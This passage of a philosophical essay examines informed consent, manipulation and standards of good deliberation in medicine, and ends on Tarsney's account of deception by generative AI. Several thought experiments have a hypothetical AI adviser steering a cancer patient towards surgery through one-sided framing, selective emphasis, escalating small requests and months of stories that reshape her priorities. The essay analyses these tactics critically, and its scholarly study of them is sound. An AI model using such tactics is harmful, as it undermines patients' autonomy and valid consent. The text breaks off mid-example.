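Faden and Beauchamp rejected this condition. People seldom examine their motives in this way, so the condition would disqualify many ordinary decisions that almost everyone accepts as autonomous. It would also give doctors a reason to override patients who act out of character. Reflection may also be an unreliable check, since an alcoholic's acceptance of the desire to drink may result from that desire.

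Many bioethicists worry that requiring authenticity is too demanding for practical use. White (2018), in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, argues that medicine needs the condition anyway. Leaving it out makes consent much easier to establish at the bedside, but the validity of consent then depends on the patient's decision and hardly at all on where her wishes came from, which matters if someone has manipulated them.

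### How much does she have to understand?

Even substantial understanding may be too strict a requirement for valid consent. People who join clinical trials often still believe that their doctor will choose the treatment that suits them best, even after a researcher has carefully explained that it will be chosen at random. Researchers call this mistake the therapeutic misconception. O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, takes Faden and Beauchamp to require that subjects understand every fact material to their decision. If that requirement is correct, researchers have been violating their subjects' rights on a huge scale for years, however well they explained their trials. O'Neil thinks responsibility for the mistake must at some point pass to the subject.

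Defenders of autonomous authorization can reply that "substantial" leaves room for some mistakes, and that a researcher who reasonably believes a subject has understood is not to blame. These replies make the conclusion less alarming, but they leave open which mistakes are tolerable, and not knowing that chance will pick your treatment is a fairly large mistake.

Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that for consent to be valid, a person needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. She is consenting to whatever the other party will be allowed to do that was forbidden before, and both of them must understand this in the same way.

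In one test case, Vincent agrees to let his doctor put a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures a hypodermic syringe, but the doctor means a far larger gun needle, which he would have refused. If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, his consent covers the gun needle, even though he pictured the wrong kind. If he took the doctor to mean a hypodermic specifically, they miscommunicated and he did not consent to anything.

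Risks aren't among the things a person must understand, but Millum and Bromwich say a doctor still may not keep quiet about them. They compare two cases in which an oncologist tells Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, about two risks of an experimental injection. In the first, the injection has further risks that no scientist knows about. In the second, the oncologist knows of a third risk and conceals it. Miguel agrees both times with the same beliefs about the injection, yet only the concealment seems to make his consent invalid, so his ignorance can't be the explanation. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the oncologist takes illegitimate control of his decision by withholding something she has reason to think would matter to him.

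O'Neil objects that Millum and Bromwich's account excuses negligence. Suppose a researcher sincerely tells a cancer patient that a trial drug has a small chance of stopping his disease, but the trial's doses are too low to work, and she should have known that. She has no superior knowledge to exploit, so their account treats his consent as valid, but O'Neil thinks it should not.

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, explains negligence through the duties of the person who asks for consent. A doctor must take reasonable steps to put the patient in a good position to decide. If the doctor neglects this duty and the patient agrees as a result, the doctor can't appeal to that agreement. The principle covers more than information. In one example, an anxious patient's consent to an operation is invalid because a physician first gave her a sedative known to make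 people think less clearly and worry less about risks. But the duty has limits, so a patient who chooses not to read a clear leaflet generally can't complain later that she didn't know what it said.

Dougherty also thinks valid consent requires a minimum level of understanding, however hard the doctor has tried to inform the patient. In his example, a refugee is trapped under a damaged building, and a medic who shares no language with him could pull him out at a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers carries a 10% risk that the building will collapse and kill him, and propping up the building would crush his foot. The medic can convey only the idea of moving him, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has done everything possible, but the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. Dougherty concludes that the refugee's consent is invalid and that the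 medic must act in his best interests instead.

Millum and Bromwich could answer that the refugee did validly agree to be moved, and that the medic has to weigh the risks only out of concern for the refugee's welfare. The medic would do much the same thing on either account. The case is more persuasive as a warning about relying on agreement from someone who doesn't know there are other options. Dougherty's minimum is also hard to apply, because it requires a "sufficiently favorable position" to choose, and what is sufficient varies by decision.

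### Fair dealing

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer's account of valid consent depends least on the patient's state of mind. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), they argue that a researcher may act on someone's consent after treating her fairly and responding reasonably to what she said or did. They also argue that researchers need fair notice of when they can rely on a subject's consent, and that researchers' responsibility for what she understands must have reasonable limits.

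In an earlier example from Miller and Wertheimer, a man asks to borrow a neighbour's lawn blower. She mishears this as "lawn mower" and says yes, although she would not have lent the blower. People may disagree about whether she consented, but for Miller and Wertheimer the important moral question is whether he does anything wrong by taking the blower, and he does not.

Wertheimer takes a similar view of voluntariness. As O'Neil explains it, pressure makes consent involuntary only if the researcher has wrongfully removed or refused an option that the subject would have preferred. A homeless man who joins a risky study for the money consents voluntarily, because the payment adds an option. Some versions of autonomous authorization count his consent as involuntary, because his alternatives are unacceptable. O'Neil replies that a cancer patient's alternative to chemotherapy is death, and nobody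 thinks that makes her consent involuntary. By contrast, a researcher might promise a subject $100 for each of four stages, then refuse to pay him when he wants to leave after two. If the subject stays only to get his money, his consent to the remaining stages is involuntary.

Millum and Bromwich reply that being permitted to act differs from having valid consent. A doctor may reasonably treat a man whose early Alzheimer's disease nobody has noticed, but the man's consent is invalid if he has no idea what is going on. The difference matters in practice whenever someone can undo what was done. For example, if the neighbour had asked to keep the lawn blower, the mistake would surely affect whether he had to give it back.

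Suppose a patient agrees to an operation without knowing about a serious risk that would have changed her mind. Whether her consent is valid depends on the theory of consent and on why she didn't know.

| Why she didn't know | Autonomous authorization | Millum and Bromwich | Dougherty | Fair transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had discovered the risk | Disputed | Valid | Probably valid | Valid |
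| The doctor hid it | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| The doctor should have known but didn't | Invalid | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| The doctor explained it well, but she didn't take it in | Invalid | Valid | Invalid if the doctor realises | Valid |
| The doctor had no way to explain it | Invalid | Valid | Invalid | Probably valid |

The fair-transaction view gives plausible answers in most of these cases, but applying it depends on knowing what fairness requires. This is fairly clear for hidden risks, because doctors have well-established duties to disclose them, but much less clear for emphasis, tone and timing. To decide whether a frightening description makes consent invalid, we would first have to decide whether it was unfair, which is close to asking whether it was manipulative.

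### When the wording changes the choice

Framing is a harder test, because the patient may have all the facts. In the lung cancer experiment by McNeil and colleagues, each person saw either survival figures or mortality figures, and the share choosing radiation was 26 percentage points higher with mortality figures. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in every 100 would have chosen differently had they seen the other version. That is nearly a third of the 82 in 100 who chose surgery after seeing the survival figures.

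Surgery was also more attractive when the researchers named the treatments than when they left them unidentified, and when they gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. DeGrazia and Millum describe a similar study of angioplasty, a procedure to open narrowed arteries. Patients in a clinic waiting room watched a video. Some were told at the end that 99% of people have no complications, and others that one in a hundred do. When the only purpose was to relieve chest pain, significantly more of those who heard the 99% figure said they would agree to the procedure.

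Suppose the AI adviser gives the lung cancer patient only the survival figures, hoping she will choose surgery, and she does. On Faden and Beauchamp's theory, she has authorized the operation intentionally. She probably also has substantial understanding, since she could work out the number of deaths by subtraction, though she may never have thought in terms of deaths. If she would have chosen surgery anyway, the frame didn't control her. If she belongs to the third who would have switched, it may have, and neither she nor the adviser can tell which group she is in. If the wording had instead come from a leaflet whose author never thought about framing, her reasoning would have been exactly the same, but the theory, oddly, wouldn't count it as controlled, because nobody was trying to control it.

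Millum and Bromwich's conditions for understanding are easily met here. The question is whether the adviser has taken illegitimate control of her decision. DeGrazia and Millum call a frame manipulative to the extent that it leads a patient to give a risk too much or too little weight. But they deny that manipulating someone's motives by itself invalidates her consent, because she still has her options and the information she needs. In their example, a man with treatable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he fears hair loss and nausea. His doctors send in a young colleague who reminds him of the daughter he never had. She laughs at his jokes, scolds him gently and asks why he is delaying, and he agrees to the chemotherapy. DeGrazia and Millum think his consent is valid and the manipulation was plausibly justified.

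This is convincing for mild charm but less convincing as a general rule, because DeGrazia and Millum also hold that illegitimate control comes in degrees and makes consent invalid when it is strong enough. They don't show that control through feelings could never be that strong. O'Neil mentions a common example, the difficulty many people have saying no to a doctor. A researcher who exploits this difficulty brings an irrelevant consideration into the subject's deliberation and may impair her consent.

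Dougherty's principle is probably stricter here. Reading out a second set of figures takes a few seconds, so it is a reasonable step towards helping the patient decide. If the adviser skips this step and she chooses surgery as a result, the adviser can't rely on her consent. On the fair-transaction view, the answer depends on what the adviser owes her. Shops may describe their goods favourably, but doctors have stricter duties of disclosure because patients can't easily find out the facts for themselves. That seems a good reason to require both sets of figures.

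Because some frame is unavoidable, an adviser may be excused for the order in which they give the figures, but not for giving only one set. They can present deaths and survivors together, and pick the order at random if it matters. The same defence works better for defaults, because something has to happen when a person makes no choice. Even so, a default doesn't produce consent. Beauchamp and Faden reject the idea that a patient's silence after a disclosure could be informed consent. DeGrazia and Millum allow that silence can be enough when everyone understands what it means, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections. A rule that makes everyone an organ donor unless they opt out would have to be very well known to meet that standard.

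A stronger defence of nudging patients is that it sometimes does them a lot of good. DeGrazia and Millum accept this defence when the expected benefit is large and no better method is available, but they think such cases are exceptional. Doctors may be biased towards aggressive treatment, and patients usually know more about what matters to them. Frequent manipulation would also undermine trust. In most cases, then, the doctor should take the time to persuade the patient.

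### Engineering agreement with true statements

An adviser can steer a patient towards surgery without telling her anything false, for example by selective emphasis. Most theories can easily explain what is wrong with this when the adviser leaves something out. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a surgeon who says that the side effects "include" infection, bleeding and pain, but doesn't mention the risk of a stroke. The statement is true, but the patient will reasonably assume that the list covers the serious risks, so the surgeon has deceived her and her consent is invalid.

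The case is harder if the adviser mentions everything but dwells on the five-year figures and rushes through the deaths during surgery. On Faden and Beauchamp's theory, this violates the understanding condition if the patient doesn't take in the risk of dying in surgery, and possibly the condition about control if the patient does. DeGrazia and Millum require the doctor to give the patient a fair opportunity to understand, so a risk buried in the middle of a long speech might not count as disclosed. Milder emphasis would pass every test, and probably should, because a doctor who stressed nothing would be hard to follow.

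Another way is to make a series of small requests. The adviser asks the patient to have a scan, then to meet the surgeon "just to talk", then to reserve a date that she can always cancel. By the time it asks for her signature, she has told her family, and backing out feels like letting people down. She understood and intended each step. If the conditions are applied to each request separately, the sequence may violate none of them.

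The strongest objection to the sequence is that the adviser concealed its plan. The patient would reasonably expect to be told that the scan was meant to lead to surgery, so hiding this could count as illegitimate control or as a failure to help her decide. But if she would have agreed to surgery even after hearing the plan, her consent is still valid under Dougherty's principle. And an adviser that announces the plan at the start and then takes her through the same steps is doing what hospitals ordinarily do. Faden and Beauchamp's distinction between authorizing and assenting may be more useful. A patient who signs because everything is already arranged could be assenting to the operation without authorizing it.

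The adviser could also change what she wants before asking for her consent. Suppose that over months of conversations about her health, it has told her many true stories about people who accepted great risks for a longer life. She used to care most about the coming year, and now she cares most about the next five. The adviser then shows her both sets of figures and asks her once. She chooses surgery, and it accepts her answer.

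Her decision meets the conditions of intention and understanding, and nobody is controlling her when she makes it. Faden and Beauchamp could extend the control condition to cover the earlier months, but they would then need to distinguish the adviser from her friends, her church and the novels she reads, all of which may also have changed what she wants. Dougherty's sedative case is similar in that the physician made the patient less worried about risk before asking for consent, but the sedative clouds that patient's thinking, whereas this patient thinks as clearly as ever. On the fair-transaction view, her consent is invalid only if her conversations with the adviser wronged her, which is the point in dispute. Restoring the authenticity condition might not help either, because if the adviser has been effective, she will accept her new priorities when she reflects on them.

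## Do these definitions need a standard of good deliberation?

The patient whose adviser spent months changing her priorities knows the figures, thinks clearly and accepts what she now wants. Anyone who still thinks the adviser damaged her reasoning has to explain how she should have reasoned instead. Most process accounts rely on such an explanation without giving one. Hanna writes of influences that affect deliberation "for the worse", Renzo of people's efforts to respond "adequately" to their reasons, and Noggle of "relevant" facts and "appropriate" emotions. Faden and Beauchamp's "substantial understanding" similarly requires someone to decide which facts a patient needs to understand. To apply any of these terms, we have to compare a person's actual reasoning with a standard of good deliberation, meaning a view of how people ought to reason.

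### Can a plain description do the job?

A psychologist can measure how far the survival frame shifts people's choices without having any view about good reasoning. But we can't tell from the size of the shift which wording misled people. For that, we would need to know how much weight ten early deaths in a hundred deserve. We can't infer this from people's choices either, because a person may choose surgery out of unusual values or by mistake.

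Defining manipulation as influence the target doesn't notice misclassifies some cases, though it looks more neutral than a standard of good deliberation. It leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which the target does notice. It also includes a doctor's calm voice when that helps a frightened patient follow the figures without her noticing its effect. The obvious reason not to call this manipulation is that the patient thinks better as a result, and that judgment relies on a standard of good deliberation.

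A list of forbidden techniques has the same problem. Noggle repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. A therapist can use the same kind of conditioning to align a patient's desires with what the patient believes she has reason to do. Noggle holds that the students manipulated Skinner because they moved him away from an ideal, and that the therapist doesn't manipulate the patient because the conditioning moves the patient towards one.

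Doctors run into this difficulty when they assess whether a patient is capable of deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes critics who want these assessments to cover emotion, because a depressed patient may understand a risk and not care about it. But strong emotion can improve a decision, and someone with no feelings would have no basis for making one. Nobody has a principled way to tell helpful emotions from harmful ones without relying on whether the assessor likes the resulting choice.

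So the case for needing some standard is strong. It leaves open whose standard that should be and how much it has to cover.

### Whose standard?

In his 1996 paper, Noggle considers three possible sources for a standard of good deliberation: an objective standard, the target's own view of good reasoning, and the influencer's view of what would be good reasoning for the target. He doubts that anyone can formulate the objective standard, because there is no procedure for determining which facts are relevant to a situation, and reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. In one example, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it. Noggle calls this manipulation because Paul himself thinks regret would be the appropriate response.

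He prefers the influencer's view for two reasons. The first is that lying also depends on what the speaker believes, since a person lies when she asserts what she believes is false, even if it turns out to be true. The second is that people would otherwise manipulate each other without knowing it, and it makes little sense to forbid an act that people can't tell they are performing. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a law against careless driving gives drivers a reason to take care even though they often don't realise they are driving carelessly.

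Claudia Mills also bases the standard on the influencer's view, while Hanna prefers an objective standard. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. DeGrazia and Millum use the target's view, saying that a manipulator gets someone to act on desires that the target would not, on reflection, consider a sufficient reason. In their example, a patient asks his doctor to transfer his records to a colleague. The doctor sighs, looks him in the eye and says how bad she feels about it, and he drops the request out of guilt.

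The following cases separate the three standards:

- **The zealot:** a doctor sincerely believes that illness is a punishment for sin. He works on a patient's guilt until she accepts surgery as a penance, although on reflection she would reject the idea.
- **The horoscope:** a patient firmly believes in astrology. Her doctor thinks it is nonsense, but gets her to agree to surgery by pointing out, truthfully, that her horoscope favours it.
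- **The benevolent lie:** a doctor knows that surgery suits a patient's priorities, and tells her that nobody dies from it so that she will agree.

| Does the doctor manipulate the patient? | Influencer's view | Target's view | Objective standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zealot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Horoscope | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benevolent lie | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it covers |

Noggle accepts the verdict on the zealot. He concludes that a sincere racist who stirs up fear of other races isn't manipulating anyone, though his conduct may be worse than that of a manipulator who only pretends to hold such views. He says the same of an advertiser who believes his own advertisements, comparing him to an eccentric who preaches that the Earth is flat and is wrong but isn't lying. This position is consistent as an account of the influencer's conduct, but it doesn't help much with consent. The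 zealot's patient signed because of guilt she had no reason to feel, and his sincerity doesn't make the decision any more her own. An AI adviser with no view about what counts as a good reason could not violate a standard set by the influencer's own views.

The horoscope is the hard case for judging deliberation by the target's own standards. An influencer could exploit any mistake the target holds deeply enough without counting as manipulative, while a friend who tells her vivid stories about failed horoscopes could count as manipulative if the target considers such stories irrelevant. One reply is that the target presumably wants her beliefs to be true, and astrology fails by that more basic standard. The philosopher Christian Tarsney similarly asks what she would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time.

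Judging manipulation by the influencer's view of good reasoning gives the right answer about the horoscope, but seems to give the wrong one in a similar case. An atheist doctor accurately tells a Catholic patient that her church permits a treatment she is worried about. Hardly anyone would call this manipulation, even though the doctor thinks the church's teaching is false. Noggle could say that church teaching is relevant for a person with her faith, but then the standard depends at least partly on the target's view of good reasoning.

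An objective standard condemns the benevolent lie if good deliberation requires true beliefs. If good deliberation requires only that the patient end up with the treatment she has most reason to choose, the lie improved her decision. Renzo avoids this result by counting a right choice made for the wrong reason as a failure. Lies that happen to be true create a further problem. Suppose the doctor believes that the cancer has spread and tells her that it hasn't, but someone misread the scan and it really hasn't. He has given her no false belief about her cancer. Noggle finds it odd that a person could lie in a sneaky way without acting manipulatively, though Hanna could call this a failed attempt at manipulation.

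The three standards may suit different questions. The influencer's view suits the question of whether the doctor acted badly. Whether the patient's agreement should count depends on her reasoning, so the standard for that has to be hers or an objective one. The influencer's view is also hard for outsiders to apply. Noggle says that to know whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. He concludes that people should mainly examine their own intentions.

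### The risk of paternalism

An objective standard gives the most plausible answers about the zealot and the horoscope, but someone has to apply it. Suppose a medical team decides that a reasonable woman would care more about the next five years than about the coming one. By their standard, a patient who chooses radiation has reasoned badly, and a doctor who frightens her into surgery hasn't manipulated her, because the doctor has brought her closer to good deliberation. The team might also discount her refusal of surgery, reasoning that she would accept it if she were thinking properly.

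Charles Culver and Bernard Gert make a similar proposal about decision-making capacity, that assessors should consider whether many people would regard a choice as irrational or seriously harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives too little protection to people with unusual values. Many people now tolerate religious refusals of treatment, but they disagree deeply about when a patient has suffered enough to stop dialysis. Clinicians therefore try to judge how a patient decides, regardless of what she chooses.

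These definitions still involve some value judgments. Some philosophers argue that a patient needs more ability to refuse a safe, life-saving treatment than to accept it, because a mistaken refusal would harm her more. Critics reply that the risk of a decision doesn't change a person's ability to make it. A cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten is equally skilled whether failure means eating scrambled eggs or losing a place at chef school. Defenders of the higher threshold can accept this. They see the threshold as a compromise between respecting people's choices and protecting them from harm, so they think it should rise with the potential harm.

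DeGrazia and Millum distinguish hard paternalism, which overrides an informed and capable person for her own good, from soft paternalism, which does so for someone who isn't capable. Hard paternalism needs a much stronger justification. An ambitious standard of good reasoning makes it easy to redescribe a capable patient who disagrees with her doctors as incapable, and so to avoid giving that stronger justification.

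A standard of good deliberation doesn't by itself give anyone permission to intervene. People have a right to make foolish decisions, so a doctor can think that a patient has reasoned badly and still have to respect her answer. A doctor can also act on doubts about a patient's reasoning without overriding her decision. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a man who asks a dentist to remove his wisdom teeth without an anaesthetic. He may not understand what the extraction involves, or he may place great value on genuine experience. The dentist can delay the extraction to find out which, without disrespecting him.

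The danger depends on what the standard covers. A rule that patients should not mistake a 10% risk for a 1% risk gives doctors little power over how patients live, but a rule about how much a year of life should matter gives doctors a great deal.

### Wrong by definition, or only badly reasoned?

Wood's argument against moralised definitions might seem to rule out any standard of good deliberation. A fully moralised definition makes wrongness part of what "manipulation" means, for example by defining it as "wrongful influence other than coercion", much as murder is wrongful killing. Wood, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks moral argument should identify objective facts that give us reasons to condemn or approve an act. If "manipulation" already means wrongful influence, we have to decide whether the adviser acted wrongly before we can call the act manipulation, so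 calling it that can't help explain why it was wrong.

This doesn't apply to a definition that contains only epistemic norms, meaning norms about belief and evidence. Saying that the adviser made a patient overlook the five-year figures implies that she should have considered them, but not that the adviser acted wrongly. We can still ask whether the adviser's action was justified. By this definition, the interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a bomb may be manipulating her and be right to do so.

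However, few definitions contain only epistemic norms. Hansel's sulking makes Gretel give his preference too much weight, but it is too much only because fairness made it her turn to choose. Whether a guilt trip induces too much guilt depends on whether the target did something wrong. In both cases, we need a moral judgement about how the target should reason, though we don't have to judge the manipulator first. Wood's charge of circularity therefore fails, but his demand for objective facts still has some force, because two people who disagree about what Gretel owes Hansel will disagree about whether he manipulated her.

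Some philosophers accept moral content in definitions of related concepts, such as coercion. DeGrazia and Millum consider a pharmacist in a public hospital who refuses to dispense a medicine without a bribe. The patient is no worse off than if he had never met the pharmacist, yet the demand seems coercive. DeGrazia and Millum explain this by comparing the patient's position with the one he is entitled to. If coercion needs a moral baseline, manipulation may sometimes need one too.

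### Reflection and self-regard

Philosophers of autonomy have a similar dispute. On procedural accounts, a choice is a person's own if she reached it in the right way, typically by reflecting on her desires and accepting them. What she chooses doesn't matter, which is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls these accounts content-neutral. On substantive accounts, she must also hold certain values or see herself in a certain way, such as someone whose own wishes count.

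Walsh presents the dispute in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* through the "willing slave" and the "deferential housewife", who both choose to give up making their own choices. A woman with lung cancer might choose surgery because her husband prefers it and she has long believed that a wife should do as her husband says. If she has thought about her deference and accepts it, a procedural account treats her decision as autonomous. A substantive account may not, because she gives her own interests no independent weight.

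Intuitions don't settle the matter because, as Khader (2020) points out, feminist theorists disagree about this kind of woman. Some think she shows that traditional lives can be autonomous, while others think she refutes any theory that says so. Walsh (2023) suggests looking at a longer stretch of time, so that a person who defers at a given moment can still be autonomous if she showed appropriate competence and reflection when she began to defer or as she continued.

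This lets procedural theorists address influences that took years to work, but "appropriate" is another normative word. They still need a standard for competence and reflection, though they have the advantage that it doesn't have to rank ways of life.

### Patients who pass the tests

The treatment of anorexia nervosa shows how serious the drawbacks of this restraint can be. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and colleagues interviewed ten young women with the illness about why they pursued weight loss and what might lead them to refuse treatment. They also gave the women the MacCAT-T, a standard interview that measures the four abilities clinicians look for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the women understood and reasoned roughly as well as healthy people. Yet most intended to go on losing weight, and they said that thinness mattered more to them than family, friends,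 work or even life. One didn't really want to die, but explained, "I wanted to lose weight, that was the main thing".

Grisso and Appelbaum (2006) summarise the puzzle in *Appreciating Anorexia*. The patients generally understood the illness and its possible consequences, but some said they would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting. The usual criteria for competence did not detect this preference.

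Ten interviews can't show how common such patients are. Elzakkers and colleagues later studied 70 adult women with anorexia. On the MacCAT-T, 43 were rated as having full capacity and 25 as having diminished capacity, while clinicians judged 46 to have full capacity and 24 to have diminished capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites these results against the claim that all patients with anorexia lack capacity. The results also show that many patients fail the ordinary tests, so the puzzle concerns a large group but not everyone with the illness.

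Tan and colleagues proposed that anorexia nervosa causes "pathological values", and that this distinguishes patients with the illness from, say, a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Many psychiatrists seem sympathetic to this view. In the survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of respondents agreed that refusals of treatment reflect the illness and do not fully reflect the patient's true wishes.

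The proposal has several problems. Even if an illness produces a value, that doesn't explain how the value impairs decision-making. Psychiatrists also define anorexia partly by an intense desire for thinness, so saying that anorexia causes the desire explains very little. And if these values are enough for incapacity, every patient who has them lacks capacity, so the diagnosis alone determines who can decide. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the complaint that such reasoning is circular.

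Asking the patient what she really values may not help either. In *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, Evans notes that patients tend to endorse their symptoms on reflection and see them as part of who they are, so a procedural test would find that their refusals are their own. Evans thinks overriding them resembles overriding the Jehovah's Witness, because both have deep and lasting commitments about what is worth dying for. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* suggests adding pathological values to the assessment, so that doctors no longer have to choose between a patient's wishes and her life. That would make the decision easier to justify on paper, but people would still disagree about which values are pathological.

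In some of these cases, English judges have found that the patient lacked capacity because she couldn't weigh information. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* discusses a ruling in which the judge wrote that one woman's compulsion to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others". But the Jehovah's Witness's faith trumps everything else too, so the strength of a value can't by itself show that someone is unable to weigh information.

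A better explanation for some patients is that their values don't determine what they do. *Problems of Control* points out that participants in Tan's studies found it very hard to eat and accept treatment even when they wanted to. Hope and colleagues compare feeling fat to seeing a straight stick look bent in water. The patient may know that she is dangerously thin and still act on the feeling. When a doctor asks her to justify refusing treatment, she may say that she would rather risk death than gain weight, but she may have constructed this preference on the spot to satisfy the doctor.

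In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) propose a test that could detect such failures without judging what anyone values. A capable patient must have values, be able to draw on them, reason with them and act on the result. Someone whose terror of needles keeps her from considering her settled wish for treatment can't draw on her values. To judge a patient incapable, an assessor needs evidence of a substantial impairment caused by some dysfunction of the brain or mind. This test improves on the ordinary ones, but a woman who consistently values thinness above her life, and acts accordingly, might still pass.

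Jennifer Hawkins is willing to judge the choice itself. On her proposal, as Harcarik and colleagues describe it, a patient can lack capacity if there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own interests and she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. That could cover the consistent patient, but it requires deciding what is good for her. These cases need not involve manipulation, but if a person can pass every procedural test while holding values that most observers think are seriously misguided, someone manipulated into holding such values could pass the same tests.

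### How little might be enough?

A standard of good deliberation could require only that a person have consistent preferences and be open to evidence, without ranking early survival against late survival. Someone whose choice changes with the wording of the figures does not meet the consistency requirement, whichever treatment is better for her. An adviser who knows this has a reason to show her both wordings.

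Openness to evidence covers other cases. Harcarik and colleagues mention a case described by the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern, in which a patient, Ms G, refused dialysis after her husband told her he was leaving. Halpern thinks emotions like Ms G's can fix beliefs so firmly that no evidence will shift them. We can recognise that problem without deciding whether life on dialysis is worth living.

Thin requirements, such as consistency and willingness to look at evidence, are still norms. They need thresholds, because most people are bad at using information about risk and doctors don't question their capacity every time. Thin norms also give little guidance on how much guilt someone should feel, or what she owes a sulking friend. And a patient whose priorities were changed by an adviser may still meet them, since she may be perfectly consistent and willing to look at any evidence.

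Barnhill suggests judging particular features of an influence, which avoids some of these difficulties. Cass Sunstein similarly proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is good enough to decide which ones governments should regulate. A hospital could require its adviser to give both sets of figures and forbid it to ask again after a refusal, without adopting any theory of reasoning. The hospital would still need a reason to require the five-year survival figures and not the surgeon's date of birth, but nearly everyone agrees on that choice, which is enough agreement for one hospital's rule.

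People disagree about whether a woman should care more about the coming year or the next five. The hospital could avoid that question by forbidding the adviser to hide that it is trying to change her priorities. This rule would cover the months of carefully chosen stories if the adviser hid their purpose. If the adviser announced that purpose at the start and still changed her priorities, the hospital would have to find some other fault with the stories or accept her new priorities as her own.

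## Can the person's own reflection supply the standard?

A medical team that decides how a patient should reason can easily end up also deciding what she should care about. One could instead ask what the patient herself would think if she had the facts and enough time to consider them. *Deception and manipulation in generative AI* (Tarsney 2025, *Philosophical Studies*) proposes a definition of this kind for AI systems' statements. It is an endorsement account, so it depends on where an influence leads a person rather than on how her reasoning gets there.

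### What the definition has to cover

People put up with a good deal of mild deception from each other. A car maker may advertise that its car won a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Buyers have some protection because they expect this and because the advertiser is not much cleverer than they are. Tarsney thinks neither protection will hold against AI systems that can write a different message for each of millions of people, so he wants a stricter standard for AI than the one people apply to each other.

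The standard should cover true statements that mislead. A politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes", knowing that everyone will, has said nothing false. Owain Evans and colleagues suggested in 2021 that developers concentrate on preventing false statements, and that users guard against subtler tricks by asking questions. A user might ask the system whether she would change her mind after a day of independent research. Tarsney finds this useful but insufficient, because someone reading an advertisement can't ask questions, and a capable system could win so much trust that a user never thinks of the right one.

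The standard should also not depend on claims about what an AI system believes or intends. Philosophers disagree about whether these systems have mental states, and a system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whether or not it has them. Tarsney therefore defines deception and manipulation by their effects on the person who receives the message.

Finally, Tarsney wants the standard to be subjective, meaning it comes from the person herself. An objective standard would allow a system to hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people keep the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or to exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. He takes no position on paternalism in general, but he doesn't want AI developers or regulators to decide which beliefs and values their systems should promote.

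### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney says that a person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question or choice when she has seen all the available information relevant to it and had enough time to deliberate, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity, for instance on the public internet. For the woman choosing between surgery and radiation, this would include the survival figures in both wordings, the trials behind them and other patients' accounts of each treatment, and she might need weeks to go through it all.

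Philosophers often imagine much better conditions than Tarsney's semi-ideal ones. His patient doesn't know about undiscovered risks, has limited time, and may reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions from what she reads. He accepts these limits because nobody can find out what a perfectly rational version of her would choose, and people who claim to know would probably be passing off their own views as hers. But a researcher could put a real person in nearly semi-ideal conditions and ask her. Deliberative polls, which give ordinary people balanced briefings and time for discussion, come fairly close to those conditions, and researchers have compared their effects with those of conversations with AI.

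By this standard, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

The semi-ideal patient "endorses" a choice if she judges it rational or appropriate for the actual patient, in the actual patient's circumstances. In an earlier version of his paper, Tarsney in effect used what the semi-ideal patient would do herself as the standard. This standard fails when the best thing to do is find out more. A patient who hasn't seen the five-year figures should read them before deciding, but her semi-ideal counterpart has already seen them and would simply choose. An adviser that persuaded the patient to wait and read the figures would therefore have led her away from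 the standard. The philosopher Michael Smith had made the same objection to similar theories in ethics, and Tarsney changed his definition to meet it.

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two choices, so Tarsney ranks them. On his account, a statement is manipulative if it tends to make a person choose something that she would, from a semi-ideal standpoint, regard as worse than what she would have chosen if the speaker had said nothing. Suppose the patient would have chosen radiation, but an adviser that gives only the survival figures gets her to choose surgery. This is manipulation if she would rank radiation higher on reflection, but not if she would rank surgery higher.

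Tarsney doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, so open nagging can count as well. He points out that advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for. Motives play no part in the definition, so an adviser that makes a sound case for surgery only because the hospital rewards it for signatures does not manipulate a patient who would endorse surgery.

### A worked example

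Suppose the patient wonders whether she will be able to climb the stairs to her flat six months after surgery. Her credence (the probability she assigns to this) is 0.3. Under semi-ideal conditions it would be 0.6. The adviser tells her something about recovery.

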